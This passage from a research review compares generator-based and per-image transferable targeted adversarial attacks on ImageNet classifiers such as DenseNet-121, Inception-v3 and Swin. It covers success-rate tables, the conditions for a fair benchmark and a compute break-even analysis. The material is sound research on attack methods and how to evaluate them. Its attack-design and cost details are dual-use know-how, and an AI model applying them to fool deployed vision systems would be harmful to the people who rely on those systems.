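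At a budget of 8, the logit attack with this averaging reached 44.8% on DenseNet-121 and TTP reached 38.6%. At 16 the two were almost level, at 78.8% and 79.5%. TTP had the higher average at 16, 64.9% against 59.1%, because it did much better on Inception-v3 (39.8% against 23.2%). Zeng and colleagues downloaded TTP's released generators and do not mention retraining them, so their result at 8 has the same possible flaw as the result above.

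*Everywhere Attack*, a second paper by Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), starts from the observation that different classifiers use different parts of an image to identify the same target class. The attack divides the image into 16 blocks. At each step, it picks nine blocks at random, pads each to full size, and pushes all nine, along with the whole image, towards the target class, so every part of the image has to work as an attack on its own.

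They added this scheme to six per-image attacks and compared them with two generators. The surrogate was again ResNet-50, the budget was 16, and there were ten target classes. Swin is a vision transformer.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM (mixes in other images' features) | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| TTP (generator) | 79.5% | 75.4% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 59.8% |
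| SupHigh (suppresses rival classes) | 87.5% | 85.5% | 19.0% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| Margin (calibrated loss) | 83.3% | 75.4% | 23.4% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| SU (must also work on a crop) | 83.1% | 74.0% | 24.7% | 36.7% | 54.6% |
| Logit | 83.1% | 74.0% | 22.8% | 35.8% | 53.9% |
| C-GSP (generator) | 67.5% | 57.0% | 30.1% | 34.4% | 47.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 63.3% | 58.8% | 15.1% | 23.6% | 40.2% |

Only the version built on CFM beat TTP on average. The other five did well on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 but fell behind TTP on Inception-v3 and Swin, the models least like the surrogate. TTP's lead on those two models is the best result for generators in the recent comparisons, because an attack that depends less on its surrogate should have its biggest advantage on models unlike it. But in Qin and colleagues' earlier tests, dimmed copies and RAP had closed the gap on Inception-v3.

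All these papers compare new per-image attacks with generators from 2021, so the comparison is now partly unfair to generators. The generator that Weng and colleagues trained with their calibrated loss beat TTP by about ten points. Their unseen models don't include Inception-v3 or a transformer, so we can't place it in the table above, but it would probably have been much harder for the per-image attacks to beat.

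### Per-image attacks that borrow from other images

CFM optimises each image separately, but at every step it mixes the surrogate's features for that image with features from other, unaltered images in the same batch. Zeng and colleagues point out that this means it is not a pure single-image method, which complicates the comparison between generators and per-image attacks. Without the Everywhere scheme, and with a different target for each image, CFM averaged 60.9% on the same four models, and the logit attack 38.6%.

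The Admix attack, which blends in other photographs, shows a smaller benefit. In an earlier comparison by Yang and colleagues, it did worse than an attack that uses only dimmed copies of the image itself. But in Qin and colleagues' targeted attacks from ResNet-50, Admix averaged 74.0% on three unseen models and dimmed copies averaged 64.8%, with momentum, random transformations and smoothing added to both. Admix also did better in Wang and colleagues' benchmark of untargeted attacks, by 56.6% to 47.9%. Two of the three tests therefore suggest that other photographs help, although some of Admix's lead may come from its usually averaging over more copies per step.

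Neither attack learns from a dataset. The borrowed images act as interference the perturbation has to overcome, and an attacker needs only enough of them to fill a batch. Mixing features inside the surrogate also changes what the surrogate computes, so CFM's gain could come as much from varying the model as from varying the images.

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced SU, which can make a perturbation work on many images while training it on only one. The method is based on the observation that perturbations which work on many images also tend to transfer well between models. SU trains the perturbation on both the whole image and a random crop of it, and encourages the surrogate to respond to the two in similar ways. In Zeng and colleagues' 2024 tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SU scored only two or three points more than the logit attack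 on each of three unseen models.

Zhao, Liu and Larson ran the logit attack on a plain grey image, for 300 steps per target class, and added each resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. They tested each pattern only on its surrogate, the model used to make it, so the experiment measures generalisation across images and not transfer to other models. The patterns produced the chosen class for an average of 65.9% of photographs on VGG-16, about 22% on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and under 5% on Inception-v3. For some surrogates, then, a targeted pattern can work on most photographs even though the attacker used none to make it.

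### Generators in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark covers the most attacks. Its untargeted results at a budget of 16 include CDA and LTP, two of the generators discussed earlier. The last column averages over eight ordinary classifiers (including ResNet-50) and five defences.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic repeated steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
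| Momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| MEF (seeks flat regions) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS (many transformed copies) | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 75.1% |

The LTP generator does twice as well as momentum but worse than OPS, whose lead comes mostly from the transformers and the defences. On VGG-16 and Inception-v3, the best generators and the best attacks optimised for each image all score so close to 100% that they barely differ.

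In targeted attacks, the best per-image method was L2T, which learns which transformations to apply at each step. Its success rate averaged 56.6% across the 13 models. The best generator, M3D, which trains against two surrogates, averaged 46.8%. Everywhere averaged 41.3%, CFM 37.7%, TTP 29.9% and the logit attack 14.8%.

These rankings are less reliable than they look because the attacks may not all have used the same surrogate. The paper's attacks use ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise, and the captions for the per-image tables confirm this, but the captions for the generator tables don't list a surrogate. Two of the untargeted generators, ADA and GE-AdvGAN, fooled VGG-16 on about 90% of images and ResNet-50 on about 70%, which would be strange if they had trained against ResNet-50. Another, DSVA, trains on features from two self-supervised transformers.

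TTP's figures are also odd. It produced the target class on ResNet-50 for 71.1% of images in the benchmark, but for 97.0% in Naseer and colleagues' own tests. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet-50 weights, which were trained with stronger augmentation and are harder to fool. If they tested a generator trained against the old weights on the new ones, the "surrogate" was really an unseen model. According to the captions, the logit attack did use ResNet-50 as its surrogate, but it succeeded on only 57.2% of images there, although 300 steps would normally be plenty against a surrogate.

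Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories, partly because attackers can combine them. They also find that several newer per-image attacks do worse than variance tuning, an older method, and blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Weak baselines therefore seem to be a problem in research on per-image attacks as well as on generators.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

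The basic attack's success rate depends heavily on the set-up. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, it fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images in the benchmark and on 78.0% in Qin and colleagues' tests. Qin and colleagues ran 400 steps instead of the benchmark's ten, and their VGG-16 uses batch normalisation, a way of rescaling signals inside the network. Naseer and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation are easier to fool in targeted attacks. The two papers probably also used different ResNet-50 weights. A generator that fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images could therefore look much better or much worse than the basic attack, depending on which figure it was compared with.

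A fair comparison gives both attacks the same surrogate with the same weights, and the same unseen models, test images and target classes. The choice of target classes can change the result. The logit attack from ResNet-50 transferred to VGG-16 on 72.5% of images with TTP's ten targets and on 62.7% with a different target for each image.

The choice of target class can even reverse which loss works better. Zhao, Liu and Larson varied the target's rank in the surrogate's predictions for the clean image. When the target ranked second, cross-entropy had a success rate of 89.9%, compared with 83.8% for the logit loss. When it ranked last of the 1,000 classes, the logit loss did better, with 52.8% compared with 25.1%.

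Each attack should also run until it stops improving, because equal step counts can favour whichever method learns fastest. In one of Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests with several surrogates, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% to 51.6%) but lost after 100 (84.4% to 87.7%). A generator should likewise be trained separately for each budget until its success on held-out images levels off.

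To test the effect of training images, both attacks also need the same loss and similar transformations. Researchers should tune both attacks without using the unseen models. Before testing, they should save the altered images as ordinary image files, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because many papers test unrounded pixel values that such files can't store.

### When a generator becomes cheaper

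A comparison should also count computation, where generators have an undoubted advantage once they are trained. TTP's training set has 50,000 photographs, and Naseer and colleagues go through it 20 times, with an altered copy of every photograph. For each target class, the surrogate therefore has to process

$$50{,}000 \times 20 \times 2 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

images. A per-image attack with 300 steps needs 300 passes per image, so the two cost the same at $2{,}000{,}000 / 300 \approx 6{,}700$ attacked images. Below that number the per-image attack is cheaper, and above it the generator is.

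Zhao, Liu and Larson's attack took about three seconds per image on a single graphics processor, so 6,700 images would take between five and six hours.

Stronger per-image attacks use more passes per step, so they reach the break-even point much sooner. SU needs two passes per step, and Everywhere needs ten. With its published settings, RAP makes eight extra passes at each step after the first hundred.

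| Per-image attack | Surrogate passes per image | Break-even (images per target class) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, 300 steps | 300 | 6,700 |
| SU, 300 steps | 600 | 3,300 |
| Everywhere, 200 steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| RAP, 400 steps | about 2,800 | about 700 |

The calculation leaves out some of the computation needed to train the generator. The generator has to process every training image and update its weights, which may add substantially to the total. TTP's training loop also passes pictures of the target class through the surrogate, which adds another million passes over the whole run. An attacker could avoid most of these by storing the surrogate's outputs, since there are only 1,300 pictures per class.

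The number of target classes matters even more. TTP needs a new generator for every combination of target class and surrogate, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take two billion passes, or about 230 days at the speed above. A per-image attack takes the same amount of compute whichever class the attacker chooses. C-GSP needs fewer generators because it trains one for ten classes, but it transferred less well than TTP in both of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons.

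An attacker may not need 20 epochs, however. In one of Naseer and colleagues' tests, TTP trained for one epoch beat the older generators trained for twenty. One epoch takes 100,000 passes, so TTP would break even with the 300-step attack at about 330 images, though its attacks would presumably succeed less often than after 20 epochs.

Training on 5,000 photographs for 200 epochs processes the same number of images, counting repeats, as training on 50,000 for 20 epochs. Once trained, the generator is fast in either case, so computation is also no reason to prefer a large training set.

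### What a generator's lead says about its training images

TTP's 66-point lead on DenseNet-121 almost disappeared when the per-image attack got more steps and a better loss, without any new images, so the lead is not strong evidence for learning from many images. Any comparison between whole attacks has this weakness, because the generator and the per-image attack differ in loss, transformations, smoothing and amount of training as well as in data. AnyAttack's mixed results against SU and SASD-WS are hard to interpret for the same reason.

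RAP's win over TTP shows that an attacker can match TTP's transfer to DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 without TTP's 50,000 photographs. Swin is the exception so far. In the Everywhere tests, the best attack that used no images other than the one being attacked reached 39.4% on Swin, five points below TTP. RAP's win doesn't show that the photographs were useless, because the same generator might have done even worse with fewer.

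Comparing the two generators also gives little support to the idea that training set size is decisive. Zeng and colleagues trained C-GSP on ImageNet's training set, which has about 26 times as many photographs as TTP's, but C-GSP averaged 12.5 points less than TTP. C-GSP had to handle ten target classes with one network, which probably hurt it, and the extra images didn't make up for that.

A cleaner test would vary only the number of training images, then compare the results with per-image attacks. Researchers could train TTP's generator on one image, then on ten, a hundred and so on up to 50,000, with the same loss, the same altered copies and enough updates each time for the loss to level off. A generator trained on a single image is itself a kind of per-image attack, except that the optimiser adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. If it already transferred better than an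 ordinary per-image attack, the advantage would come from the network. An advantage that appeared only as the training set grew would be due to the additional images. Naseer and colleagues trained on paintings as well as photographs but report no test that varies only the number of images, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.
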